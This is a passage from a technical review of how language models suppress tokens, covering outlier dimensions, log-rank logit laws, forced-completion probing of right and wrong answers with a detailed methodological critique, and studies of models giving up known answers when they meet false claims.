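Larger models have a similar mechanism in the entries of the final state. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. An outlier dimension is an entry of the last layer's state whose magnitude is extremely large for at least half of all inputs. Each model has between 4 and 38 of them among several thousand entries. The researchers set these dimensions to zero and gave the models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia. They then counted how often each model predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted.

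| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without them (%) | Different tokens predicted | Different tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
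| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, accuracy fell and the predictions became more varied and included more rare tokens. Zeroing the same number of random entries changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia 12B predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times. The last three models behave differently, so this solution is common but not necessary.

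The boost hardly depends on context. In Pythia 12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 points to the logit of "the" even where the model correctly predicts "States". The model still predicts "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions together raise its logit by more than that. Adding 5 points to the logits of a small set of common tokens gives the same probabilities as subtracting 5 points from the logits of all other tokens.

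Macocco and colleagues leave open whether outlier dimensions and token frequency neurons are parts of one mechanism. In Pythia 12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the vector $b$ fall on outlier dimensions. But four of the five models that fit the pattern have no such vector, and in those models the last feed-forward layer seems to be an important source of the outlier dimensions.

The boost also develops after the model starts to favor common words. At step 500 of training, Pythia 12B already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference to accuracy. Dozens appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, but removing them didn't do much damage until later.

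### Tokens that are never correct

Many vocabularies contain tokens that almost never occur in the training text. The model has to keep them improbable everywhere, and it can do so with one direction for all of them. If $h$ is the normalised final state, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the unembedding vector of a token that is not the correct one by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, p_i\, h$$

Tokens that are never correct all move away from the same states, so after many steps their vectors should point in similar directions. *To See the Unseen* (2026) measured this in four models. The average cosine similarity between unused tokens was 0.78, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.24, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 for used ones. The effect was weaker in larger models.

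*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses the shared direction to detect such tokens and interprets it as a learned constant in the residual stream that gives them all very negative logits. This is attenuation in the first sense, but it acts on the tokens as a group. The constant is present regardless of the text, and the model does not detect any of these tokens as a candidate.

Suppressing a group this way seems to have very little effect on the loss. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026), small models predicted text one byte at a time, which requires 256 outputs. Adding 3,840 outputs that were never correct, for a total of 4,096, changed the loss only from 2.259 to 2.264, which is within the variation between runs. The final state had just 32 entries, so the model could not have used a separate direction for each added output.

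Full-sized models also have far more tokens than entries in the final state, which affects how they learn. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured five model families and found that 95% to 99% of the norm of the gradient on the logits lay in directions that cannot pass back through the unembedding to the rest of the network. The part that does pass back preserves the direction of the push on the correct token, but the pushes on low-probability tokens become mostly noise.

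Godey and Artzi conclude that this makes training much less efficient. Murugan accepts the measurement but disputes the conclusion, because the blocked part of the gradient still trains the unembedding vectors. Removing that part from the vectors' updates in a small model raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Both findings are compatible with training adjusting the tail largely through the unembedding vectors. Neurons and heads get little usable feedback about any particular improbable token, which would make it hard for training to build a separate suppressor for each one.

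### How logits fall with rank

The tail also has a regular overall shape. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest, ignoring which token each belonged to. In ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, tested on ten books, the logit at rank $r$ was approximately

$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r$$

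where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately at each position. The average slope $\alpha$ was between 1.41 and 1.70 in every model. The fit explained about 99% of the variation among the top 2,000 logits.

Putting this into the softmax makes probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With a slope of 1.5, each doubling of the rank lowers the logit by about 1 point and divides the probability by 2.8. The logit falls by 11.4 points between ranks 1 and 2,000. If the law continued to the end of GPT-2's vocabulary, it would fall only another 4.8 points over the remaining 48,000 tokens, so most of the drop would happen among the first few thousand.

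But the fit covers only the top 2,000 logits, and *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining logits differently. In its example from Llama 3 8B, most logits form a bell curve, with a few tokens far above it. The highest logit was usually more than ten standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 128,256 random draws from a bell curve would be only about 4.4 standard deviations above it, so the leading token does not belong to the same distribution as the rest. With a standard deviation of 1.9, which the paper uses as typical, the bell curve would put the lowest logit about 12.5 points below the one at rank 2,000, while the log-rank law with a slope of 1.6 would put it only 6.7 points below.

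Narashiman and colleagues also rebuilt whole distributions from the top 500 logits and a fitted line for the rest. The result differed from the true distribution by about 3% of the total probability. That is accurate enough for many practical purposes, but this measure hardly tests the deep tail, where even large relative errors involve very little probability.

The straight line is mostly a consequence of sorting. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve fit it just as well as a model's logits do. Training changes the slope. In two Pythia models, the slope for the top 500 logits was 0.20 before training, passed 1.1 by step 512 and ended at 1.57 and 1.62. The line briefly fit poorly in between, explaining only 68% and 81% of the variation at step 64.

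Part of the increase in slope during training could come from growth in the overall scale of the logits, rather than from the model learning a special shape. Dividing all the logits by a temperature $T$ also divides the slope by $T$, so multiplying random numbers with a slope of 0.3 by five would give a slope of 1.5. The slope also varies from one position to the next. It tends to be higher where the model is more confident, though its correlation with entropy is modest at −0.33.

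Narashiman and colleagues explain only part of the law. A model that predicted perfectly would have logits equal to the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities, plus a constant. The law would then mean that the plausible continuations of real text follow a power law, so it would need explaining as a property of language rather than of the model. They do not explain why language should have this property, or why training gives models with different designs and data such similar slopes.

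### Which tokens each account covers

The log-rank law describes how low the token at each rank will be, regardless of which token it is or why it is there, so it is compatible with every account of suppression. If a neuron pushes "again" from rank 3 to rank 300, the tokens in between each move up one place and the curve can stay almost the same.

Shared settings and token-specific suppression mostly affect different tokens. The suppression neurons and heads act on a few plausible candidates, while word frequency and the shared direction of unused tokens can lower the scores of tens of thousands of tokens in contexts where nothing has raised them. Word frequency alone could account for several points of the gap between a leading token and a one-in-a-million token, though no study has measured how much it contributes.

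The two do compete in repeated text. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 lowers the logit of the token that the model is about to copy, and neuron 2378 shrinks all the logits when the model is copying confidently. Either could explain why the copied token ends up less probable than the copying heads alone would make it. However, lowering one logit raises all the other probabilities by the same factor, whereas shrinking every logit raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Comparing the probabilities of two very unlikely tokens, with and without each component, would show which effect dominates in a given passage.

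Adjustments shared across the vocabulary work least well for common words in the wrong place. After "The United", "the" should be very unlikely, but its frequency raises its probability, and in Pythia 12B the outlier dimensions do too. Raising the model's confidence would lower the probability of "the" only if "States" were already more likely than "the", and making "States" more likely requires a component that responds to "United".

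## The rotation account: forcing a model to read right and wrong answers

The rotation account holds that wrong answers differ from right ones in the direction of the model's internal state, not in the strength of any signal. The main evidence comes from experiments that Marín published in March 2026 and reinterpreted in a July revision.

### Forced-completion probing

In Marín's method, forced-completion probing, the researcher appends a right or wrong answer to a question, rather than letting the model choose one, and records how the model's internal state changes when it reads that answer. For example, if the question asks for the emergency number in the United States, "911" is right and "999", the British number, is wrong. The model processes the question three times, once followed by "911", once followed by "999", and once with nothing added.

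At each layer, this gives a state $h^+$ at the right answer, a state $h^-$ at the wrong answer, and a state $h^q$ at the end of the bare question. Marín subtracts the last of these from the other two to get the displacement vectors:

$$d^+ = h^+ - h^q, \qquad d^- = h^- - h^q$$

The vectors $d^+$ and $d^-$ show how far and in which direction the state moves when the model reads an answer. Marín compares their directions by cosine similarity and their lengths by the norm ratio $\eta = \lVert d^+\rVert / \lVert d^-\rVert$. If the vectors were (5, 0) and (3, 4), both would have length 5, so the norm ratio would be 1 and the cosine 0.6, which is pure rotation. If they were (5, 0) and (10, 0), the cosine would be 1 and the norm ratio 0.5, so the answers would differ only in signal strength.

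Marín also applies the logit lens to the forced runs and calculates a commitment ratio from the logits of the right token, $z_+$, and the wrong token, $z_-$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\exp(z_+)}{\exp(z_+) + \exp(z_-)}$$

This is the right token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. At 0.5 they are equally likely, and at 0.08 the wrong token is 11.5 times as likely as the right one.

Marín wrote 300 questions, 100 each on financial compliance, medical protocols and transport rules. In 182 of them, a superficial cue favours the wrong answer. For example, one question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. In another 66, such a cue favours the right answer, and in the remaining 52 the answer does not depend on specialist facts. The seven models have 1 to 13 billion parameters. Marín excluded one, Qwen2 1.5B,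 because its tokenizer splits some of the answers into several tokens.

### Equal lengths, different directions

The mean cosine between the displacement vectors was 1.00 at the embedding layer, before any attention or feed-forward layer. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 at intermediate depth, an angle of about 37 to 49 degrees. The mean norm ratio stayed within 5.5% of 1 at all four depths that Marín lists. The table also gives each model's lowest average commitment ratio in the wrong-answer runs.

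| Model | Norm ratio, half depth | Norm ratio, last layer | Lowest commitment ratio | Odds for the wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.992 | 1.022 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.999 | 1.014 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.010 | 1.019 | 0.13 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.996 | 1.055 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.996 | 1.022 | 0.32 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.006 | 1.027 | 0.25 | 3.0 to 1 |

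Direction accounts for most of the distance between the two states. If the displacement vectors have lengths $r_+$ and $r_-$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the squared distance is

$$\lVert d^+ - d^-\rVert^2 = (r_+ - r_-)^2 + 2\,r_+ r_-\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

If the cosine is 0.7 and the lengths differ by 10%, the term that contains the angle makes up more than 98% of the total.

In the right-answer runs, the commitment ratio rose to between 0.72 and 0.93 by the last layer. Marín also trained linear classifiers to tell from a state whether the model had read a right or a wrong answer. Their accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, at 74% in Llama 3.2 1B and 85% in Llama 2 13B, then fell by 7 to 12 points towards the end.

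### From active suppression to an observation

The first version of the paper drew much bolder conclusions from four models. Marín argued that the larger models retrieve the right answer and then drive the internal state away from it, and called this "active suppression". Qwen2 1.5B showed no effect and StableLM-2 1.6B showed a moderate one, so Marín proposed that the ability to process factual constraints appears at about 1.6 billion parameters.

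The revision added three models and withdrew both conclusions. Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than the proposed threshold, has a lower commitment ratio in the wrong-answer runs than StableLM-2. Marín now attributes Qwen2's flat result to the splitting of its answers and leaves open whether any threshold exists. The revised paper calls the rotation an observation rather than a causal account and acknowledges that the model may simply be conforming to the token it has been made to read.

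The earlier interpretation also appeared outside the paper, in MLOps Community's post *Hallucinations in LLMs Are Not a Bug in the Data* (May 2026). Marín supplied the answers in the wrong-answer runs, but the post presents them as confident wrong answers that the model itself produced. It also describes the low commitment ratio as an override of what the model knows.

### Rejection or conformity

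In the wrong-answer runs, the right token loses probability, despite the paper's title. The commitment ratio falls as low as 0.08, whereas it would be above 0.5 if the model rejected "999" after reading it and favoured "911". In both kinds of run, the state comes to favour whichever token the model has just read. Marín already gave this interpretation in the first version, comparing the result to a confirmation bias in which the model reinforces a wrong token once it has entered the text.

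The commitment ratio is also weak evidence of how the model chooses an answer. A language model predicts each token from the state just before it, so the state at the end of the bare question, which is the same in all three runs, determines the probabilities of "911" and "999". The model uses the state at "999" to predict what comes after "999", where a full stop may be far more likely than either number. If "999" had a probability of 0.23% there and "911" a probability of 0.02%, the odds would be 11.5 to 1 even though both tokens were very unlikely. A ratio of two probabilities also can't show whether the network raised the probability of "999" or lowered that of "911".

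To distinguish rejection from conformity, researchers would need to append a random token such as "table" to the same questions. If the model were responding to a false answer, "999" should have a different effect from "table". If it were conforming to whatever it reads, "table" should become more likely relative to "911", just as "999" does, and the two displacement vectors should be about the same length. Marín describes this control but has not run it.

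The closest existing evidence favours conformity. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The word became more likely as an answer in all five models they tested, including Llama 2 13B. Words that had appeared in the context often became 10 to 100 times as likely, from starting probabilities of between 0.001% and 0.1%. In the four models without instruction training, an irrelevant or random context also slightly lowered the right answer's logit. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as a positive average value of

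$$\log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q)$$

where $w$ is a token in the context $c$ and $q$ is the question.

An effect of this size could produce Marín's result. Suppose a model would give "911" three times the probability of "999". If reading "999" made it 35 times as likely relative to "911", "999" would lead by almost 12 to 1. The comparison is imperfect because Niu and colleagues put the random word before the question, while Marín measured the state directly at the appended answer, where an immediate repetition is usually unlikely. Niu and colleagues also found a stronger effect when the context contained a false statement than when it contained a true one, so the content of the text matters as well as the presence of a word. Switching off 3% to 10% of the attention heads largely removed the effect, which suggests a way to test how much of Marín's result comes from copying.

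The logit lens may exaggerate conformity too. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. In those layers, the lens would be detecting the input rather than a prediction. Marín did not test those two models, and the lowest commitment ratios in Llama 2 and Mistral occur 85% and 91% of the way through the network, where the lens is usually more reliable. Repeating the measurement with the tuned lens would help settle this.

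### Why a norm ratio near 1 is expected

The average lengths should be equal even if the model encoded none of the relevant facts. Unless correctness predicts how far a token moves the state, right answers should move it further than wrong ones about half the time. Suppose the vectors for the last token of the question and the two answer tokens have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Both displacement vectors then have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the norm ratio is 1. Their cosine is 0.5 because the same question vector is subtracted in both. Two arbitrary words would therefore produce rotation at equal length without any factual processing.

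The result still counts against the view Marín set out to test, that right answers generally produce a much stronger signal than wrong ones. But it is not evidence that models represent falsehood by rotation. It would be evidence only if the angle between a right and a wrong answer differed from the angle between two equally plausible right answers or two equally wrong ones.

A mean near 1 can also hide large differences in individual questions. The standard deviation of the norm ratio in Gemma 2 2B was 0.218 at the last layer, so one displacement vector was often a fifth longer than the other. Marín therefore describes the vectors as equal in length on average across questions.

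The last-layer means in the table are all slightly above 1, by 2.4 to 4.4 standard errors. Averaging ratios raises the mean slightly even when there is no real difference, but in most of these models that accounts for only about half a percentage point. Right answers therefore seem to move the final state slightly further than wrong ones, though the difference is too small to support the signal-strength view.

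### Which token did the code read?

A cosine of 1.00 at the embedding layer is hard to reconcile with two different appended tokens. A state there contains only its own token's vector, so "911" and "999" should produce different displacement vectors. With the idealised vectors above, the cosine would be 0.5. A cosine of 1.00 would require the vectors read in the two runs to be nearly identical.

The commitment ratios have the same problem. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio starts at 0.50 in the right-answer runs. This model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding by default in PyTorch's builder, *llama3_2_3b*. If the code had read the appended token's own state, the logit lens should have given that token a much higher logit than its rival, and the ratio should have started near 1.

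Marín's sample answers suggest an explanation. The methods specify single-token answers, but the samples are whole sentences. One question is whether a 68-year-old retiree should choose high-yield or treasury bonds. The right answer recommends treasury bonds and explains the risk of default, while the wrong answer recommends high-yield bonds for their return. Both end in a full stop. Marín mentions reading the state at the last token when explaining why Qwen2 was excluded. If the code did this with whole sentences, it read a full stop in both runs, so the cosine would be exactly 1 at the embedding layer. The commitment ratio there would also be the same in both runs, and its average would be close to 0.50 if a full stop favours neither the right tokens nor the wrong ones overall. The appendices do not describe the extraction in enough detail to confirm this.

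If that is what happened, the experiment did not isolate correctness, because the two answers would also differ in length and wording. The angle would grow because attention carries information from different words to the same full stop, and the commitment ratio would measure which answer's token is more likely to follow a finished sentence.

Part of Marín's attention result would also follow automatically. Marín marked certain words as important to the right answer and measured the share of attention they received, which was 60% to 65% in the right-answer runs and 42% to 46% in the wrong-answer runs. In the bond example, the marked words are "retired", "default", "risk", "inappropriate" and "retiree". Only "retired" occurs in the question. The other four occur in the right answer, and none of the five occurs in the wrong one. If the model read the full answers, it could attend to those four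 words only in the right-answer run.

Even "911" is not a single token in every model. *Tokenization counts* (2024) lists Llama 2 and Mistral among the models whose tokenizers split numbers into digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen also do this, while Llama 3 keeps numbers such as 100 whole. Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and probably Gemma 2 2B would therefore split "911" and "999" into three tokens each, both starting with "9". Marín excluded Qwen2 for splitting answers but kept these three. How much this matters depends on how many of the 300 answers contain numbers.

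### What the classifiers may have learned

The classifiers might also have learned how right answers tend to be worded. Marín found that classifiers trained on one subject worked on the others, best between finance and medicine and less well for transport. They must have learned something more general than individual words, but that could still be a habit of writing that the subjects share. In the sample answers about bonds and medicines, for instance, the right ones mention a risk, while the wrong ones praise a benefit.

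Studies with stricter comparisons show that this concern is serious. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared classifiers that read internal states with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer. The simple classifier did at least as well on answers the models had generated themselves. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether internal states help predict whether a small model will answer correctly. Using internal states improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points over the best predictor based on features of the prompt, and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions.

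*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also includes an experiment that avoids the problem. The model is given the moves of an ant on a grid, followed by a proposed final position. Every wrong position is the right one for another path, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it is correct, and a classifier given only the answer scored exactly 50%. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, a classifier using its internal states reached 70%, compared with 59% for the model's own preference between the answers. On long paths, the figures were 58% and 54%. Internal states can therefore hold information about correctness that does not come from wording. Marín could test for such information by reusing each right answer as the wrong answer to another question.

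### The patching result

Marín used activation patching to look for a layer that produces the difference between the runs. At each layer in turn, Marín copied the state from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run and measured how far the right token's logit recovered:

$$e = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{wrong run}}}{z_{\text{right run}} - z_{\text{wrong run}}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. In Llama 2 13B, the average was close to 0 at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was between 0.16 and 0.23, with a standard deviation of almost 1. In StableLM-2, it was about 1 or more at every depth, which Marín attributed to a coding error, so he excluded that model. Marín concludes that no single layer stands out in the two remaining models, but does not claim this proves that the effect is spread over many layers.

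The experiment as Marín describes it could not have identified a responsible layer. If the answers are single tokens, the two runs are identical up to the answer. Copying the whole state at the answer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run therefore makes the rest of the two runs identical, and recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. After a patch at the first layer, the later layers still perform their computation on the patched state. The patch does not have to supply that computation, so its inability to do so, which is one of Marín's reasons for rejecting StableLM-2's result, does not count against the result.

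The values near 0 in Llama 2 13B are therefore more surprising. Longer answers could explain low recovery in the early layers, because later layers would still attend to the unpatched words of the wrong answer. But they probably don't explain low recovery near the end of the network, where little computation remains. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the patching result is not evidence for or against a localised mechanism.

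### How a truth direction could arise

Other work provides better evidence that models represent whether a statement is true, and a theory of how they do it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes that a model compares the answer it predicted with the answer it then reads. The paper analyses a one-layer transformer trained on pairs of facts in which either both answers are right or both are random.

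The layer learns to add the expected answer when it reads a subject and to subtract the actual answer when it reads that. It does the reverse with the subjects, subtracting the one it reads and adding the one to which the answer belongs. After "France" and "Paris", these contributions cancel. After "France" and "Rome", they leave

$$-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$$

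where $e$ stands for an embedding and $u$ for an unembedding vector, with all the learned coefficients set to 1. A false statement therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose every state also contains a fixed component of length 2, at right angles to the rest. After a true statement, nothing else remains, so dividing by the total length gives the fixed component a value of 1. After a false statement, the four leftover vectors of length 1 bring the total length to $\sqrt{8}$, and the fixed component shrinks to 0.71. A linear classifier can therefore separate true from false statements by this component. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can separate them in the toy model without normalisation.

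Marín's contrast between stronger and rotated signals is therefore less sharp than it seems, because this model encodes the same information as a length before the normalisation and as a direction after it. The normalisation also lets the model use this information. After a true statement the state is shorter, and rescaling it makes the logits for the next answer larger, so the model predicts that answer more confidently.

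The theory does not explain Marín's commitment ratios. After "France" and "Rome", the toy model's state favours "Paris" and disfavours "Rome", but Marín found that the state in his models favours the wrong token. If those models make this kind of comparison, something else, such as copying, must outweigh it.

A model has a reason to learn to separate true statements from false ones only if true statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles with annotations of which reported events had happened. About 2.1% of the events had not happened, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread evenly. Small transformers trained on artificial facts, 99% of them true, memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the linear separation between true and false appeared suddenly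 after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on statements about which languages people speak. Two false statements before a question lowered the right answer's probability by a factor of 4.55 compared with two true ones. A linear classifier distinguished true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When they added three times the difference between the average true and false states at layer 11, the right answer usually became more likely, even after false statements. This is causal evidence that the direction between those averages affects predictions, though they do not expect large models to contain exactly the same mechanism as the toy model.

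These results suggest another reason the right token might lose probability in Marín's experiment. A wrong answer may be evidence that the text is unreliable, and a model that predicts more errors should give right answers less probability. This effect would be distinct from both rejection of the wrong token and simple copying. Appending a random token would not be enough to identify the effect, since a random token might also make the text seem unreliable. Researchers would have to ask an unrelated question next and check whether its right answer had also become less likely.

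### When the model chooses its own answer

Forced answers show how a model responds to text, but the rotation account concerns which token the model chooses. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) let Qwen2.5-1.5B write freely, generating 20 completions for each of 61 prompts. Of these prompts, 27 produced at least two right and two wrong completions. Right and wrong completions of the same prompt started from an identical state, before the first token was generated. Random sampling then chose different tokens, and in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed in detail, the model's predictions diverged clearly at the next step.

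For these prompts, the same state led to both right and wrong completions, and the difference appeared only after the model had read its own first token. The state therefore had not turned away from the wrong answer before the model gave it. This resembles Marín's experiment, except that here the token was sampled. The earlier state still set the odds of a wrong completion. A classifier-like predictor based on the state at layer 15 predicted each prompt's rate of wrong completions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78.

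Akarlar also exchanged states between right and wrong completions just after they diverged. Putting a state from a wrong completion into a right one made the result wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse corrected at most 33.3%. Without intervention, new samples from the same prompts were right 10.4% of the time. Akarlar takes the difference between the two directions as a sign that wrong paths are more stable than right ones. But all the control experiments tested attempts to correct an answer, so it is unclear how often an unrelated state would also have made a right completion wrong.

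The samples are also small, with each rate based on 24 trials on eight prompts. The same one-step correction at layer 20 succeeded in 33.3%, 29.2% and 12.5% of trials in three parts of the study. The comparison with a state from a different prompt fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$). Akarlar tested only one small model and measured the distance between right and wrong states without separating length from direction, so equal-length rotation remains untested in free generation.

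## Whether turning a vector differs from lowering a logit

At the network's output, turning the internal state is the same thing as lowering a wrong token's logit, because a transformer computes its logits from the direction of the final state, not its length. The rotation account, which treats the two as alternatives, can still differ from other accounts in how it explains the state's final direction, which depends on what each component added and at which layer.

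### What the final normalisation discards

LayerNorm and RMSNorm both rescale the final state to a fixed length of $\sqrt{d}$, so two states that point the same way produce the same logits, even if one was a hundred times longer before normalization.

LayerNorm discards slightly more. As *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains, subtracting the average from every entry removes the part of the state that lies along the uniform vector, whose entries are all equal. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states the consequence as an equation, which holds for any positive $a$ and any $b$:

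$$\mathrm{LN}(a h + b\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{LN}(h)$$

The equation is slightly inexact in practice. To avoid dividing by zero, LayerNorm adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, 0.00001 in GPT-2 Small. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that this divides the result by an extra factor, $\sqrt{1+\epsilon/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the state's entries. If the variance were 1, halving the state would change the logits by about 0.0015%.

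Apart from that, a token's logit depends only on an angle. If $w_i$ includes the learned constants that multiply the normalised state, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $w_i$ and that state, then

$$z_i = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_i\rVert \cos\theta_i$$

The unembedding vectors do not change while the model runs, so a token's logit can fall only if the final state turns away from the token's vector. LayerNorm may also add an amount to each logit that depends on the token but not on the text.

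A small difference in angle can make a large difference in probability. For a final state with 4,096 entries, the length $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. If all the unembedding vectors have length 1, a token at 77.5 degrees to the final state has a logit of 13.8 and a token at 90 degrees has a logit of 0. The 12.5-degree difference makes the first token about a million times as probable as the second.

### One final state, several descriptions

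An example with a two-entry state shows how the accounts are related. The right token's unembedding vector is (1, 0) and the wrong token's is (0, 1), so the logits are the entries of the normalised state. The state before normalisation is (3, 4), and to keep the numbers simple, normalisation scales it to length 1.

| Change | State | Length | Logits after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.60, 0.80 |
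| Halve the whole state | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Subtract 2 from the wrong token's entry | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 0.83, 0.55 |
| Add 3 to the right token's entry | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 0.83, 0.55 |
| Turn the state by 19.4 degrees at constant length | (4.16, 2.77) | 5 | 0.83, 0.55 |

Halving the state has no effect. The subtraction is attenuation in the first sense and the addition is promotion, but both turn the state by 19.4 degrees, the same angle as the pure rotation. Attenuation in the second sense can produce the same turn. If one attention head had contributed (0, 2) to the original state, shrinking that head's output to zero would also leave (3, 2).

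The final logits alone cannot show whether a component lowered the wrong token's entry. When a component adds 3 to the right token's entry, the wrong token's logit falls from 0.80 to 0.55, even though its entry is still 4. The addition makes the state vector longer, so normalisation divides every entry by a larger number.

Attenuation and promotion give identical final states here partly because there are only two tokens. Suppose the state has a third entry of 1 for an irrelevant token. Subtracting 2 from the wrong token's entry gives (3, 2, 1), which normalises to (0.80, 0.53, 0.27), while adding 3 to the right token's entry gives (6, 4, 1), which normalises to (0.82, 0.55, 0.14). To match the subtraction using promotion alone, the network would also have to double the irrelevant token's entry. Both changes still rotate the normalised state. An entropy neuron also rotates it, towards directions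 nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors.

Rotation can compete with the other accounts only as a claim about how the residual stream reaches its final state, for instance that it keeps its length while it turns. But such a turn includes a subtraction. To get from (3, 4) to (4.16, 2.77), the network has to add (1.16, −1.23), which lowers the wrong token's entry by 1.23. In any number of dimensions, if the state keeps its length and a token's logit falls, the sum of everything added to the state must point partly away from that token's unembedding vector. Rotation at constant length is therefore a case of attenuation in the first sense, though several components may share the subtraction and none of them has to have detected the token.

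### When a false claim displaces a known answer

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, tested whether a vector's length or its direction explains why a model gives up an answer it knows. They took 300 questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, and added false claims presented as facts or as the preferred answer. They ran 1,500 trials on Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B, and analysed only cases in which the model answered correctly without the false claim and wrongly with it. The suppressed token is therefore the right answer, as in the experiments with forbidden words.

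For each case, Zhang and Lin subtracted the state at the end of the plain question, $x$, from the state at the end of the question with the false claim, $x'$. They call the difference $\Delta$ the interference vector. Their "manifold dilution" hypothesis is that the false claim makes the state much longer, so the normalisation shrinks the part that favours the right answer. The norm ratio $\rho = \lVert x\rVert / \lVert x'\rVert$ should then be well below 1. Their "orthogonal interference" hypothesis is that $\Delta$ is nearly at right angles to the right answer's unembedding vector and turns the state away from it. The cosine between $\Delta$ and the unembedding vector should then be near 0. If the model suppresses the right answer directly, they expect a cosine of −1.

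| Model | Norm ratio | Effect of length alone on the right answer's logit | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.978 | 2% smaller | −0.060 | 93° |
| Qwen3-4B | about 1.01 | 1% larger | −0.115 | 97° |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | 6% larger | −0.146 | 98° |

Zhang and Lin reject dilution as a general explanation, and their measurements support this. Even in Llama, the only model in which the state grew longer, dilution would reduce a logit of 20 to about 19.6. The logits they measured fell from clearly positive values to around zero or below, mostly in the last fifth of the layers. In the two-entry example, by contrast, adding 3 to the right token's entry gives a norm ratio of 0.69, which reduces the wrong token's logit by almost a third.

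They accept orthogonal interference and conclude that the model does not suppress the right answer but bypasses it, leaving its knowledge intact. This does not follow. An exact formula for the right answer's new logit shows why:

$$z' = \rho\left(z + \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w\rVert\,\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\cos\varphi\right)$$

Here $z$ is the old logit, $w$ is the right answer's unembedding vector and $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. Since $\rho$ is close to 1, nearly all of a large fall in the logit must come from the second term, which is negative only if $\Delta$ points partly away from $w$. The interference therefore subtracts from the right answer's logit, and the small negative cosines measure that subtraction.

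The signal for the right answer can shrink even when the length of the whole state stays the same. If a state turns from (4, 3) to (3, 4), its length is 5 both times, but the first entry, which belongs to the right token, shrinks by a quarter. Marín's norm ratios near 1 therefore don't show that the signal is intact.

### How large a small cosine can be

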